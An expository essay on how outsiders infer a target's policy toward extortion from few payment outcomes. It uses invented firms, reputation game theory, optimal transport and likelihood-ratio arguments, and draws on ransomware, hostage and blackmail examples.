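# How outsiders infer a policy toward threats from few and noisy outcomes

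## Threats, responses and the rules behind them

Firms that receive ransom demands, defendants who face repeated lawsuits and governments whose citizens have been kidnapped must decide each time whether to pay. Potential extortionists watch these decisions to judge whether a demand would bring in money, and regulators and other possible victims watch for their own reasons. Economists and political scientists have studied this situation with game theory, mostly as a problem of reputation. In their simplest models, a party is either tough or soft. Many real parties fall in between, accepting some losses rather than paying but giving in when refusal would be ruinous.

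Suppose a firm has received four demands, refused three and paid one. The next extortionist could explain this record in several ways. The firm may be tough and have lost its nerve once, or it may be soft and have been lucky three times. It may also have followed the same rule every time, and the case where it paid was worse than the others.

A few terms help keep these readings apart. The firm is the target, the party that demands something and threatens harm is the threatener, and anyone who sees outcomes but not the reasons for them is an observer. The four outcomes are the target's record, and the share of threats that ended in payment, here one in four, is its pay rate. A response is what the target did on one occasion. A policy is the rule behind the responses, and it also covers cases that have not happened yet. A target with an always-refuse policy refuses whatever the circumstances,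 while one with a conditional policy responds according to the circumstances, above all how much it would lose by refusing.

A government's declared policy may differ from the one it follows. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) describes the refusal to negotiate with hostage-takers as a pillar of United States antiterrorism policy and notes that Israel had taken the same stance. Yet the Reagan administration traded arms for the release of three hostages in 1985 and 1986, and in May 1974 Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized at Maalot. *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) asks when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating. In its game, as Sandler and Arce explain it, the government does not know before an incident how much it would lose by refusing. If the hostages are valuable enough,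 keeping the pledge is worse for the government than breaking it, and the government regrets having made it.

Those episodes may mean that the governments' policy of refusing concessions collapsed, or that the policy was conditional and they would concede only when the stakes were very high, despite saying publicly that they never would. An observer who accepts the first reading would expect them to concede for the next, less valuable hostage, while one who accepts the second would expect them to refuse.

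### The threshold rule

Under the simplest conditional policy, the target decides each case separately. Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, adapted models of kidnapping to ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. In their one-off game, the victim pays whenever losing the files would cost more than the ransom. The loss is close to zero for someone with a recent backup and large for someone with valuable files and no copy. A victim's advance vow never to pay is not credible, because the victim does better by paying once the files are encrypted. Cartwright and colleagues noted in a footnote that this may differ for governments or firms that face repeated attacks. Such targets have a reason to refuse if refusal builds a reputation that deters later attackers.

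That reason can enter the rule as a number. Let L be the loss the target will suffer if it refuses, and d the threatener's demand. Under the threshold rule the target pays only if

L > d + k,

where k is the deterrence premium, the extra loss that the target will bear in one case in order to discourage later threats. Setting k at zero gives back the one-off rule. Setting k above any loss the target could suffer gives an always-refuse policy. Everything in between is conditional.

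*“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks*, a theoretical study of several firms that each decide repeatedly whether to pay, starts from the assumption that paying encourages more attacks and so raises the chance of a later breach for the payer and for others. The harm to the payer gives even a self-interested firm a reason to choose a premium k above zero. The harm to others is a reason for a larger premium than such a firm would choose, because it bears the whole cost of refusing but gets only part of the benefit.

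The running example is an invented firm, firm A, with all sums in millions. Its loss from refusing a demand varies from case to case and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum W of 10. At the low end, the attackers have locked a server that the firm can rebuild over a weekend, and at the high end they hold the only copy of its customer records. Firm A's premium is 4, so it pays a demand of 2 if its loss from refusing would exceed 6, which happens in 40% of cases.

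Suppose the loss, L, would be 5 and firm A could avoid it for 2. If firm A refuses, it loses 3 more than it had to, in order to deter threats that nobody has made yet. An observer who cannot see L learns only that firm A refused.

### How the premium deters

Suppose that the threatener knows firm A's rule and the spread of its losses but cannot see L in the case at hand, makes one demand and does not bargain. A demand of d succeeds with probability 1 − (d + k)/W, so on average it brings in

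d(1 − (d + k)/W).

A higher demand earns the threatener more when the target pays, but the target pays less often. The threatener's average takings are highest at d = (W − k)/2, where they equal (W − k)²/(4W). The best demand against firm A is therefore 3. Firm A pays it in 30% of cases, so the threatener collects 0.9 on average.

*An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Cartwright, 2020) treats a ransomware criminal as a monopolist setting a price. The criminal knows how willingness to pay varies across the population but not how much any one victim would pay. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues surveyed 149 people at the University of Kent, mostly students, about the value of their computer files. Based on the compensation respondents would have wanted for losing the files, they estimated that the most profitable ransom was about £950.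 Only around 10% of victims would pay it, for a profit of £99 per victim. At £150, more than 40% would pay, but the profit would drop to about £60 per victim. The survey is weak evidence of what a hospital or a bank would pay, and Hernandez-Castro and colleagues offer it only as a proof of concept. Regardless of the exact figures, a threatener can profit even when most targets refuse, so a low payment rate does not by itself show that threats have stopped being worthwhile.

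They also remark that a victim's reasons for paying or not paying are irrelevant to the criminal, who cares only about the most the victim would pay. For firm A that amount is L − k, so a premium of 4 has the same effect on the threatener as a cut of 4 in every loss the firm might suffer, and a firm with a stubborn board looks the same as one with good backups.

The table gives the results for firm A and for otherwise identical firms with different premiums. In each row, the threatener knows the premium and makes its best demand given that premium. The last column includes both the ransoms the firm pays and the losses it suffers when it refuses.

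| Premium k | Threatener's best demand | Pay rate at that demand | Threatener's average takings | Firm's average cost per threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 4 (firm A) | 3 | 30% | 0.9 | 3.35 |
| 6 | 2 | 20% | 0.4 | 3.60 |

If an attack costs the threatener 0.5, threatening firm A still yields a profit of 0.4, but threatening the firm with a premium of 6 yields a loss of 0.1, so the threatener leaves that firm alone. That firm would still pay a demand of 2 whenever its loss exceeded 8. Any premium above roughly 5.5 would deter this threatener, and a larger one would only add cost.

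Always refusing would also keep the threatener away, and it is a simpler rule to explain, but it leads to larger losses than a conditional policy when a threat comes anyway. A firm that always refuses loses 5 on average per threat, against 3.6 for the firm with a premium of 6 that faces a demand of 2. Threats still come because some threateners misjudge their target and others gain from the harm itself. Sandler and Arce point out that a fanatical group may take hostages even when it believes the government's pledge, because a failed negotiation still brings publicity or martyrdom.

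All of this assumes that the threatener knows k. If the threatener instead takes firm A for a firm with no premium and demands 5, firm A pays only if its loss exceeds 9. Its average cost is 4.55 per threat, 0.8 more than it would have paid out and lost with no premium, and it deters nobody. Conversely, a firm with no premium that threateners believe to have a premium of 6 receives no threats and bears no cost. Every soft target would like to pass for a tough one, and threateners know it, so a target's own description of its policy is weak evidence.

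### Why anyone would believe it

Past refusals look like better evidence than announcements because refusing brings a loss, but economists had difficulty explaining why they are evidence at all. The difficulty goes back to the chain store problem, which Reinhard Selten posed in 1978. A chain has branches in many towns, and in each town in turn a possible competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If one does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that costs them both money. Entry corresponds to a threat, a price war to refusal, and sharing the market to payment. Common sense suggests that the chain should fight the first few entrants to deter the rest.

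Selten showed that the argument fails if everyone is rational and knows everyone else's payoffs. In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares, and the last competitor enters. In the town before that, a fight could not change what happens in the last one, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) pointed out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that this result is odd, because even if the chain had fought every entrant so far, the next one would still expect it to share. The same logic applies to firm A's premium. On the last threat the firm will ever face, a premium has no benefit, so k is zero. It then has no benefit on the threat before, and so on back to the first.

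The common-sense result returns once the competitors have a little doubt about the chain. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, let the competitors put a small probability on the chain being "strong", meaning that it gains from a price war. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the chain always loses by fighting, but the competitors cannot rule out that it is following some simple rule of behaviour, such as fighting every time. Later work calls a player of that kind a commitment type. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a survey of this literature, define commitment types as players who have no payoffs and carry out a fixed strategy, whereas payoff types do whatever serves them best. They add that the line is not sharp, since a player who always takes the same action can also be described as caring only about taking that action.

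Observers who are unsure of the target's type can learn about it through Bayesian updating. They begin with a probability for each type the target might be. After each outcome, they multiply each probability by the chance that a target of that type would have produced that outcome, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

Kreps and Wilson work through a case in which competitors start with a probability of 1/10 that the chain is strong. A competitor gains half a unit if the chain shares and loses half a unit if it fights. In a row of a hundred towns, the first 97 competitors stay out. Even an ordinary chain would fight almost any of them, because sharing once would reveal that it is ordinary and lead all the remaining competitors to enter. The reputation weakens only near the end, and the third competitor from last enters. A strong chain then fights for certain, and an ordinary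 one fights with probability 1/3. If the chain fights, the next competitor compares 1/10 × 1 = 0.1 for a strong chain with 9/10 × 1/3 = 0.3 for an ordinary one, and raises the probability of a strong chain from 1/10 to 1/4.

The initial doubt can be much smaller. By their formula, a probability of one in a thousand still keeps out everyone except the last nine, no matter how many towns come before them. But Milgrom and Roberts found that a reputation is worth more, and justifies a larger sacrifice, when there are more occasions left to use it. A firm that expects many threats can therefore justify a larger k than one that expects a single threat.

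In that model one act of sharing destroys the reputation for good. A strong chain never shares, so a competitor who sees it happen puts the probability of a strong chain at zero. For a target that claims always to refuse, the same holds. For a target with a conditional policy it is the wrong inference, because paying in the worst cases is part of the policy. The theory has room for this. A commitment type may follow any strategy, and Mailath and Samuelson mention one who chooses an action with probability 2/3 every time. To an observer who cannot see L, the firm with a premium of 6 is a player of that sort: faced with demands of 2, it refuses with probability 0.8. (Other rules would give the same figure.)

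Suppose the firm with three refusals and one payment faced four demands for 2 and paid only the last. Suppose also that the observer saw every case, which concealed payments often prevent, and began by giving equal probability to three policies: always refuse, a premium of 6, and a premium of 4. Under these policies, a firm refuses a demand of 2 with probability 1, 0.8 and 0.6 respectively. After three refusals, the observer puts 58% on always refuse, 30% on the premium of 6 and 12% on the premium of 4. The payment rules out always refuse and leaves the other two policies almost equally likely, with 54% on the premium of 6 and 46% on the premium of 4.

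The payment changes the decision of the next threatener, whose attack would again cost 0.5. Before the payment, the best demand would have brought in about 0.2 on average, because it seemed likely that the firm never paid anyone. Now the best demand brings in about 0.6, so the threatener attacks. If the firm's premium was in fact 6, the firm had followed its rule in all four cases, and a threatener who knew the rule would have expected 0.4 and not attacked.

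## Why the same record fits different rules

The observer in that example knew the distribution of the firm's losses and had to work out only its premium. Real observers seldom know either. Two more invented firms show how much this matters. Firm B has no premium (k = 0) but has good backups, so its loss from refusing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10/3, whereas firm A's runs from 0 to 10. Firm C ignores its losses and pays at random 40% of the time.

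At a demand of 2, all three firms pay in 40% of cases. Firm A pays if its loss would exceed 6, firm B pays if its loss would exceed 2, and firm C decides at random. An observer who sees only payments and refusals cannot tell the firms apart, no matter how many demands of 2 the firms receive.

Their policies have little in common, though. In 40% of cases firm A's loss lies between 2 and 6, and the firm refuses even though paying would be cheaper. Firm B never does this, because it refuses only when restoring its files costs less than the ransom. A regulator who wanted to reward firms for holding out, but judged them by how often they paid, would reward both equally.

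### What varied demands would reveal

Other demands would distinguish the three firms. At a demand of 1, firm A pays in 50% of cases, firm B in 70% and firm C still in 40%. At a demand of 3, they pay in 30%, 10% and 40% of cases respectively. Firm B's rate changes more than firm A's because adding 1 to the demand raises both firms' thresholds by 1, which is a tenth of the range of firm A's losses but three tenths of the range of firm B's.

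How much a threatener can make depends on which rule the firm follows. Suppose again that an attack costs 0.5. A demand of 3 is the best one against firm A, but it brings in only 0.3 on average from firm B, which is less than the attack costs. The best demand against firm B is about 1.7, which brings in about 0.8 on average. Firm C is as likely to pay a large demand as a small one, so a threatener does best by demanding as much as the firm can raise.

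Even with a full range of demands, outsiders couldn't tell some policies apart, because they would learn how L − k is distributed but not L and k separately. For example, a twin of firm A might have no premium, backups that work perfectly in 40% of cases, and a loss that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 6 in the rest. The twin would pay a demand of 1 in 50% of cases, a demand of 2 in 40% and a demand of 3 in 30%, matching firm A at these and all other demands. Outsiders would need to know the losses to tell which firm was holding out and which was well prepared.

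In practice, observers rarely have a range of demands to compare, because neither side has much reason to publish the sum and threateners don't vary it at random the way an experimenter would. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on what makes threats feasible, points out that threateners target whoever seems most likely to give in. They then ask for what they think that target will pay.

Such guesses can reverse the pattern in the data. Suppose a threatener has looked through firm A's files and can tell only whether the loss would be above or below 5. Its best demand is 0.5 when the loss would be below 5 and 3 when it would be above. Firm A pays the smaller demand in 10% of the cases where it is made, and the larger one in 60%. If the threatener had chosen its demands at random, firm A would have paid 0.5 in 55% of cases and 3 in 30%. An observer who saw every demand and response,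 but not the threatener's guesses, would conclude that firm A is more likely to pay when asked for more.

### Reputation when the circumstances are private

*Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026), a survey, notes that data often show how each of two quantities is distributed but not how the two are related. Someone observing a threatened firm, for example, may know roughly how large the losses from attacks on such firms tend to be and how often this firm pays, but not whether it pays when the losses are large.

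Luo and Wolitzky (2025), in *Marginal Reputation*, ask whether a player can still earn a reputation for acting in the right circumstances. In their model, one long-run player meets a series of opponents who each play once. In every period the long-run player receives a private signal and then acts. Later opponents see its past actions but not its signals. The player is either rational or one of several commitment types, each with its own rule for turning signals into actions.

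Their main example is a deterrence game. An opponent chooses whether to cooperate or attack. The defender receives a signal of the opponent's choice, which is correct with probability p, and then either accommodates or fights. The rule the defender would most like to be known for, called its Stackelberg strategy, is to fight if and only if the signal indicates an attack. Opponents who believed the defender followed this rule would cooperate. But if they know only that the defender has fought half the time, they can't tell whether it follows this rule or fights half the time whatever the signal. In the second case, cooperating gains them nothing, so they may as well attack.

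Fudenberg and Levine's 1992 theorem, the standard result on reputations seen through imperfect signals, is little help to the defender. It guarantees a patient player only the payoff its preferred rule would earn against the worst response that opponents could justify from how often it takes each action. In the deterrence game, that response is to attack. If signals are right 90% of the time, the defender is guaranteed a payoff of only 0.1, compared with 0.9 under full deterrence.

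Luo and Wolitzky get a better guarantee by letting opponents reason about the player's interests. Two rules that produce the same frequency of actions build the same record, so they lead to the same future. A rational player therefore chooses between them only by what they cost now. If one rule is strictly the cheapest of all those with its frequency, no rational player with that frequency would follow any other. They call such a rule confound-defeating. (The rule has to be the cheapest against every response that opponents could justify from the frequencies, since the player's costs may depend on what they do.)

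Firm A, for example, faces demands of 2 and could reach its pay rate of 40% in many ways. If it pays in the worst 40% of cases, ransoms and losses together cost it 2.6 per threat. If it chooses which 40% to pay at random, they cost 3.8, and if it pays in the mildest 40%, they cost 5. All three rules leave the same record and deter later threateners equally well, so a firm that wants to minimize its costs will pay in the worst cases.

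Finding the cheapest arrangement is an optimal transport problem, a kind of problem that originally concerned moving goods from fixed sources to fixed destinations at the least cost. The "sources" are the firm's losses and the "destinations" are its responses, 40 payments and 60 refusals in every hundred cases. In symbols, the firm chooses a joint distribution γ of losses and responses to maximise

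∫ u(L, a) dγ,

where u(L, a) is its payoff from response a when the loss would be L, and γ must reproduce both the known spread of losses and the known pay rate. A rule is confound-defeating if and only if its own γ is the unique solution.

A simpler test is strict cyclical monotonicity. A player passes if, for any group of cases, passing the responses round in a circle would leave it worse off whenever that changes any response. A firm fails if it paid when its loss from refusing would have been 3 and refused when the loss was 8, because swapping the two responses would have saved it 5.

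The test becomes easier still when signals and actions can each be ranked and a higher signal makes a higher action relatively more attractive, a property called strict supermodularity. A rule then passes if and only if it is monotone, meaning that a higher signal never leads to a lower action. Extortion is strictly supermodular because paying instead of refusing saves the target L − d, which grows with L. Every threshold rule therefore passes, whatever its premium. Paying at random and paying only in the mild cases both fail.

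The main theorem applies when observers give some probability, however small, to a commitment type that follows a particular rule, the rule is confound-defeating, and no other commitment type produces the same distribution of actions. A sufficiently patient player can then expect, in every equilibrium, almost as much as it would get by binding itself to the rule, or more. In the proof, the player follows the rule in every period. After a limited number of periods, observers predict its actions accurately and have ruled out the other commitment types. The remaining possibilities are the committed type and a rational player with the same frequency of actions. The rational player must be following almost the same rule, since otherwise it could gain by switching to another rule without anyone noticing.

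The deterrence game shows what happens when the condition fails. Fighting always costs the defender something. If it costs 0.4 after a signal of attack and 0.6 after a signal of peace, fighting back is the cheaper kind of fighting, and with signals that are 90% accurate a patient defender is assured of nearly 0.9. If fighting after a signal of peace costs only 0.2, the defender would rather fight the peaceful. Opponents know this, so they attack, and the defender gets about 0.46, no more than it could secure with no reputation at all. (This second result assumes that opponents think a committed defender very unlikely.)

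The failure limits what targets can credibly promise. Suppose a hospital group declares that it will pay only when patients would suffer most, but its finances would suffer most in other cases. It could save money by paying in those other cases instead, just as often. Observers who see only the payments, and who think the group cares mainly about its costs, have no reason to believe the declaration.

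Observers must also keep seeing actions. In Luo and Wolitzky's version for delegated decisions, others choose whether to entrust a decision to the player, and the result depends on the player sometimes getting to decide even when the others would rather it didn't. Likewise, a target needs stray threats, because a target that deterred every threatener would add nothing more to its record.

### Which of the three firms the theorem rules out

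The theorem rules out firm C if observers think that a target with a 40% pay rate tries to keep its own costs down. Such a target would not pay at random, because it could get the same record at lower cost by paying when refusal would hurt it most.

Observers who believe that some targets accommodate at random are harder to convince that a defender follows the selective rule. Luo and Wolitzky examine a deterrence game in which the defender may be committed to the selective rule or to accommodating with probability p regardless of the signal. The result then depends on how likely observers think the selective type is relative to the random one. Suppose signals are 90% accurate, and an opponent gains 0.5 by attacking a defender who accommodates and loses 0.5 if it cooperates and the defender fights anyway. By their formula, opponents cooperate only if they assign more than about 42% probability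 to the selective type. If they start at 80%, a patient defender is assured of a payoff of about 0.63. This is well below 0.9, but it rises as the random type becomes less plausible.

Firms A and B are a different matter, because both follow threshold rules. Each pays in the worst 40% of its own cases, and each does so as cheaply as possible. The theorem therefore tells an observer that the threshold lies at the 60th percentile of the target's losses, but not how large a loss that is. If losses are spread evenly from 0 to W, a firm that pays 40% of demands of 2 has a premium of

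k = 0.6W − 2.

The premium is 4 when W is 10, as for firm A, and zero when W is 10/3, as for firm B. A firm with losses of up to 5 would have a premium of 1 and the same record as A and B.

Luo and Wolitzky assume that observers have the missing information. Their observers know how the private signals are distributed, and they know what a rational player wants, because there is only one rational type. The results still hold with several rational types if all of them have the same preferred rule and it is confound-defeating for each. Luo and Wolitzky say that rational types with different preferred rules would need further analysis. Observers must also understand the monitoring, which is how actions produce the signals they see. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) shows that reputations can disappear if observers are slightly too ready to credit outcomes to luck.

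The target could try to fill in the losses missing from the record by announcing, with each payment, how bad the case was. If lying itself does the target no harm, the theorem does not cover these announcements, because every pattern of announcements is then equally easy to make. Even a slight harm from lying is enough to change that. Luo and Wolitzky give the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions whether or not defendants are guilty. If recommending the conviction of an innocent person harms the prosecutor even slightly, a patient prosecutor can earn the reputation it most wants, although judges never learn who was guilty.

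### Policies that look like chance

For some purposes, an observer loses nothing by mistaking a conditional target for a random one. *Reputation for Playing Mixed Actions* (Pei, 2021) starts from a firm that always provides good service unless its worker is sick. Customers see the service but not the worker's health, so the firm appears to choose between good and bad service at random. Game theorists call a random choice with fixed odds a mixed action and a single fixed choice a pure action.

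Pei explains that earlier theorems apply equally to both kinds of reputation if customers care only about what they and the firm do. A patient firm that keeps to its mix of actions will eventually convince customers that it will continue to do so, and it will earn at least as much as it would by committing to that mix. A threatener who only wants to know how often a demand of 2 succeeds is in the same position as these customers. A target with a conditional policy can therefore become known for refusing 60% of such demands as securely as another target can become known for refusing all of them.

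A record is harder to interpret when the player also knows a lasting secret that changes how others should respond to the same behaviour. For example, a target might be working secretly with the police, who can trace its payments. It would then be much less attractive to attack than another target that pays equally often. Losses that vary from case to case, as in Luo and Wolitzky's model, are not lasting secrets of this kind.

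A target with a lasting secret finds a mixed reputation harder to secure than a pure one. If it is trying to pass for a type that always refuses, each refusal can only make that type more likely relative to any calculating target. If it is trying to pass for a type that refuses 60% of the time, a refusal may be more typical of calculating targets with one secret, and a payment more typical of those with another. Either response can then make observers think it more likely that the target is a type they would want to attack.

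Pei works out how likely the calculating types can be before this happens. For each secret that would make observers respond in a way the player dislikes, let λ be the initial probability of a calculating player with that secret, divided by the initial probability of the commitment type. Let ψ be the highest value of that ratio at which observers would still respond as the player wishes if there were no other such secret. A patient player is sure of its commitment payoff from a mixed action, whatever its own preferences, if

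Σ λ/ψ < 1,

where the sum runs over all those secrets. For a pure action, a weaker condition is enough. Observers must respond as the player wishes at the initial ratios, and they must still do so if any of the ratios fall.

The conditions are also close to necessary. When the sum exceeds 1, Pei can construct preferences and an equilibrium in which the player gets less than its commitment payoff, as long as observers have a single best response to the commitment type and no average of the other commitment types reproduces its mix. In one example there are two troublesome secrets, each about as likely as the condition would allow if it were the only one, so the sum is about 2. A firm that can imitate a type that always exerts high effort is guaranteed a payoff of 1. If that type very occasionally exerts only moderate effort, there is an equilibrium in which the firm gets 1/2, however patient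 it is.

### Rules that depend on why the threat came

So far the private circumstance has been the size of the loss. Some writers on decision theory propose a rule that also depends on the threatener's reasons. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and recommends whichever output would lead to the best outcome. In one case, a blackmailer holds a secret that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and once she starts the program she cannot stop it herself. But she predicts perfectly what the victim will do and starts the program only if she is sure of being paid. A victim whose decision function outputs "refuse" therefore never faces the demand, so functional decision theory says to refuse.

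*Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that a target should refuse if refusing makes the threat sufficiently less likely to be made, even when paying looks like the smaller loss once the threat has arrived. The target should therefore refuse any threat that nobody would have made against a known refuser, and decide the rest by comparing the losses from paying and refusing. In terms of the threshold rule, k is unlimited for the first group and zero for the second. In theory this improves on using a single premium for all threats, because the target makes sacrifices only where they deter someone.

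The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a paper on functional decision theory for a journal, later explained his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He rejects the theory's advice to refuse blackmail, because a victim who has already received the demand cannot undo that by refusing. A later defence, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, argues that decision theory begins to merge with game theory once predictors act on what someone would do in hypothetical cases. A policy that does well overall can then look irrational in the occasional case where it goes wrong.

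In a LessWrong discussion of *Quantum suicide decision theory and the multiverse*, a contributor raised a stranger difficulty. If refusing would have prevented the threat, a true refuser would never have received it, so any threat that arrives did not depend on the refuser's policy. But a target that reasons this way will pay whenever a threat arrives, and a perfect predictor would foresee that and send one.

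Other disputes are about which dangers count as threats. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that nobody would bother to threaten a rock, so a rational agent should not build in a capacity to give in. Commenters on another LessWrong post, *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, raised the opposite case of a driver who should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill, because the boulder would have come anyway. One reply said that drivers should swerve for boulders that are there through ordinary physics, but not for boulders that someone put there because drivers swerve. The objectors answered that threateners would then try to pass for natural boulders, for instance by sending a messenger with no authority to negotiate.

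Another commenter doubted that the rule would stop threats even if everyone understood it. The target wants to make threats pointless by always refusing, but the threatener has the same reason to make refusal pointless by threatening regardless. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reaches a similar view of two agents who can read each other's source code, and finds no obvious reason why the target should prevail.

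The line can be unclear with ransomware. Suppose a firm receives ten demands of 2 and would lose more than 2 by refusing any of them. Four come from malware that criminals sent to thousands of addresses, and six from attackers who studied the firm first. The firm reasons that the mass mailing would have reached it whatever its policy, so it pays those four and refuses the other six. Its pay rate is 40%, the same as that of firms A, B and C.

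Whether the firm applied the rule correctly depends on which version of the rule one accepts. Under the version in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, paying the four is right, because one firm's refusals would not have kept it off the mailing list. Under the version in the LessWrong reply, paying is wrong, because the criminals sent the malware expecting some recipients to pay, even though they had no particular firm in mind.

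An observer cannot tell from any record of payments which version a firm follows, or whether it follows either. An auditor could at least estimate the target's loss afterwards, but the origin rule depends on what the threatener would have done if it had been certain of refusal, and the threatener holds any evidence of that. Luo and Wolitzky's argument does not help either. A given loss costs the firm the same whoever caused it, so a firm that cared only about its costs and its pay rate would ignore origins and pay in the worst cases. A 40% pay rate therefore gives an observer no reason to infer the origin rule.

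*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* proposes a rule that avoids the problem: the target ignores the threatener's reasons and gives in at random, with a probability just low enough that the threatener does not expect to gain from the threat. The post begins with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and both get nothing if the other rejects it. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the other player should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the proposer expects slightly less than the $5 from an even split.

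If an attack costs the threatener 0.5, the rule is to pay a demand of d with a probability just under 0.5/d, which is just under 50% for a demand of 1, 25% for a demand of 2 and 10% for a demand of 5. Like firm C, the target leaves the choice to chance, but it becomes less likely to pay as the demand grows, so the threatener gains nothing by asking for more. If the target can estimate its own losses from an attack, it doesn't need to choose at random. With firm A's losses and a demand of 2, paying at random a quarter of the time costs the target about 4.3 per threat, while paying in the quarter of cases where its losses would be worst costs about 3.3 and gives the threatener the same odds.

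### When the reason matters

Firms A, B and C each have a pay rate of 40%, and a threatener who plans to demand 2 from one of them, in conditions like those of the past, needs to know only that rate. The reasons behind the rate matter if the demand or the conditions change, because each firm then responds differently.

| Change from the original conditions | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
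| None (demand of 2) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| The demand rises to 3 | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Every loss grows by 2 | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| Every loss halves | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| The firm expects no more threats | 80% | 40% | 40% |

Attackers might start to steal data as well as encrypt it, which would increase losses because backups would no longer solve the whole problem. Firm B, which looked as tough as firm A, would then pay every demand of 2, because its refusals had depended entirely on its backups. Firm A would still refuse in 40% of cases.

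The last row reverses their positions. If firm A is about to close down, it has no later threats to deter, so it drops its premium and its pay rate doubles to 80%. Firm B stays at 40% because it had no premium to drop. Firm A's twin, which has no premium and has backups that often work perfectly, would also stay at 40%, even though outsiders could not have used any demand to distinguish it from firm A before.

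The pay rate of the firm that pays only mass-mailed demands depends on who attacks it. If criminals gave up mass mailings and studied every victim first, its pay rate would fall from 40% to zero, even if the demands and losses stayed the same.

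## How many cases it takes to tell two rules apart

If threateners raise their demands from 2 to 3, firms A and B no longer pay at the same rate. Firm A pays 30% of the time and firm B 10%, so an observer who sees enough cases can tell them apart. A single payment is weak evidence, because either firm might have made it. The number of cases needed depends on how much the two rules' pay rates differ and how sure the observer wants to be.

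### Weighing an outcome

The usual measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, the probability of an outcome under one rule divided by its probability under another. At a demand of 3, a payment is three times as likely from firm A as from firm B, a ratio of 3 in favour of A. A refusal gives a ratio of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, in favour of B. If the cases are independent, their ratios multiply. For the statistician Richard Royall, quoted in Error Statistics' *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), the basic rule for interpreting statistical evidence is that an observation supports whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio measures how strongly.

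Kaplow (2024), writing about evidence in court, points out that a likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, while a court usually wants to know how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence. To calculate that probability from the ratio, an observer also needs a starting probability. A likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 in favor of the rule that a firm never pays raises a starting probability of 50% to 95%, but it raises one of 1% to only 17%.

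The calculations below use a conventional target of 20 to 1, roughly where statisticians start to call evidence strong. An observer satisfied with 10 to 1 needs about a quarter fewer cases.

### From one case to many

Suppose first that a firm never pays, and the rival explanation is that it pays 40% of demands. A refusal is certain under the first rule and has probability 0.6 under the second, so each refusal multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of the first rule by 1/0.6. Five refusals give a ratio of about 13 to 1, and six give about 21 to 1.

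Conditional rules take more cases to tell apart because each rule produces both payments and refusals. When demands are 2, the firm with a premium of 6 pays 20% of the time and the firm with a premium of 4 pays 40%. Only the larger premium deters a threatener whose attack costs 0.5. Each refusal multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, in favour of the larger premium. Each payment halves it, which cancels about 2.4 refusals.

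Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If the premium is really 6, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average, per case, by

0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.230 − 0.139 ≈ 0.092.

This average is the relative entropy of the rival rule with respect to the true one. In general, if outcome x has true probability p(x) and the rival rule gives it probability q(x), the relative entropy is

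d(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

It is zero when the two rules give every outcome the same probability and positive otherwise. Mailath and Samuelson describe it as the error an observer should expect from predicting with q when the truth is p. After n cases the logarithm of the ratio will be somewhere near n times d, so the observer can expect 20-to-1 evidence after about

n ≈ ln 20 / d(p‖q)

cases. Since ln 20 is about 3, separating a premium of 6 from a premium of 4 takes about 3/0.092, or 33 cases. If the premium is really 4, the relative entropy is a little larger and the number is 29. For firms A and B at demands of 3 it is 20 when the firm is A. At demands of 2 the relative entropy between them is zero, and no number of cases is enough.

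The rule of thumb has a rigorous form. Abraham Wald, who founded the statistical theory of when to stop collecting data, proposed a test in which the observer counts cases until the likelihood ratio reaches a fixed level, such as 20. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that any test certain to reject the rival rule eventually if it is false needs at least ln(1/α)/d cases on average, where α is the greatest acceptable chance of rejecting the rival wrongly. With α at one in twenty, this is the formula above. Ville's inequality guarantees that Wald's test keeps the chance of a wrong rejection within α. If the firm's premium is really 4, the chance that its record will ever favour a premium of 6 by 20 to 1 is at most one in twenty, however long the observer watches.

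The average number of cases is slightly above this minimum because the ratio moves in jumps and usually overshoots the target. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) uses an equation of Wald's that adds the average overshoot to the logarithm of the target and divides the sum by the relative entropy. In the example, a refusal can overshoot by at most ln(4/3), so the average is between 33 and 36.

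Individual records vary a great deal around that average. Eleven refusals in a row would be enough. But an observer who stops at 33 cases has an even chance of finding 20-to-1 evidence, because that requires six payments or fewer and the firm makes 6.6 on average. A 90% chance would take roughly 80 cases. These figures assume that the cases are independent. If a firm's backups were bad for three years and then improved, its losses in those three years were correlated, and the cases from that period contain less information than the same number of independent cases.

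### Close rivals and false reports

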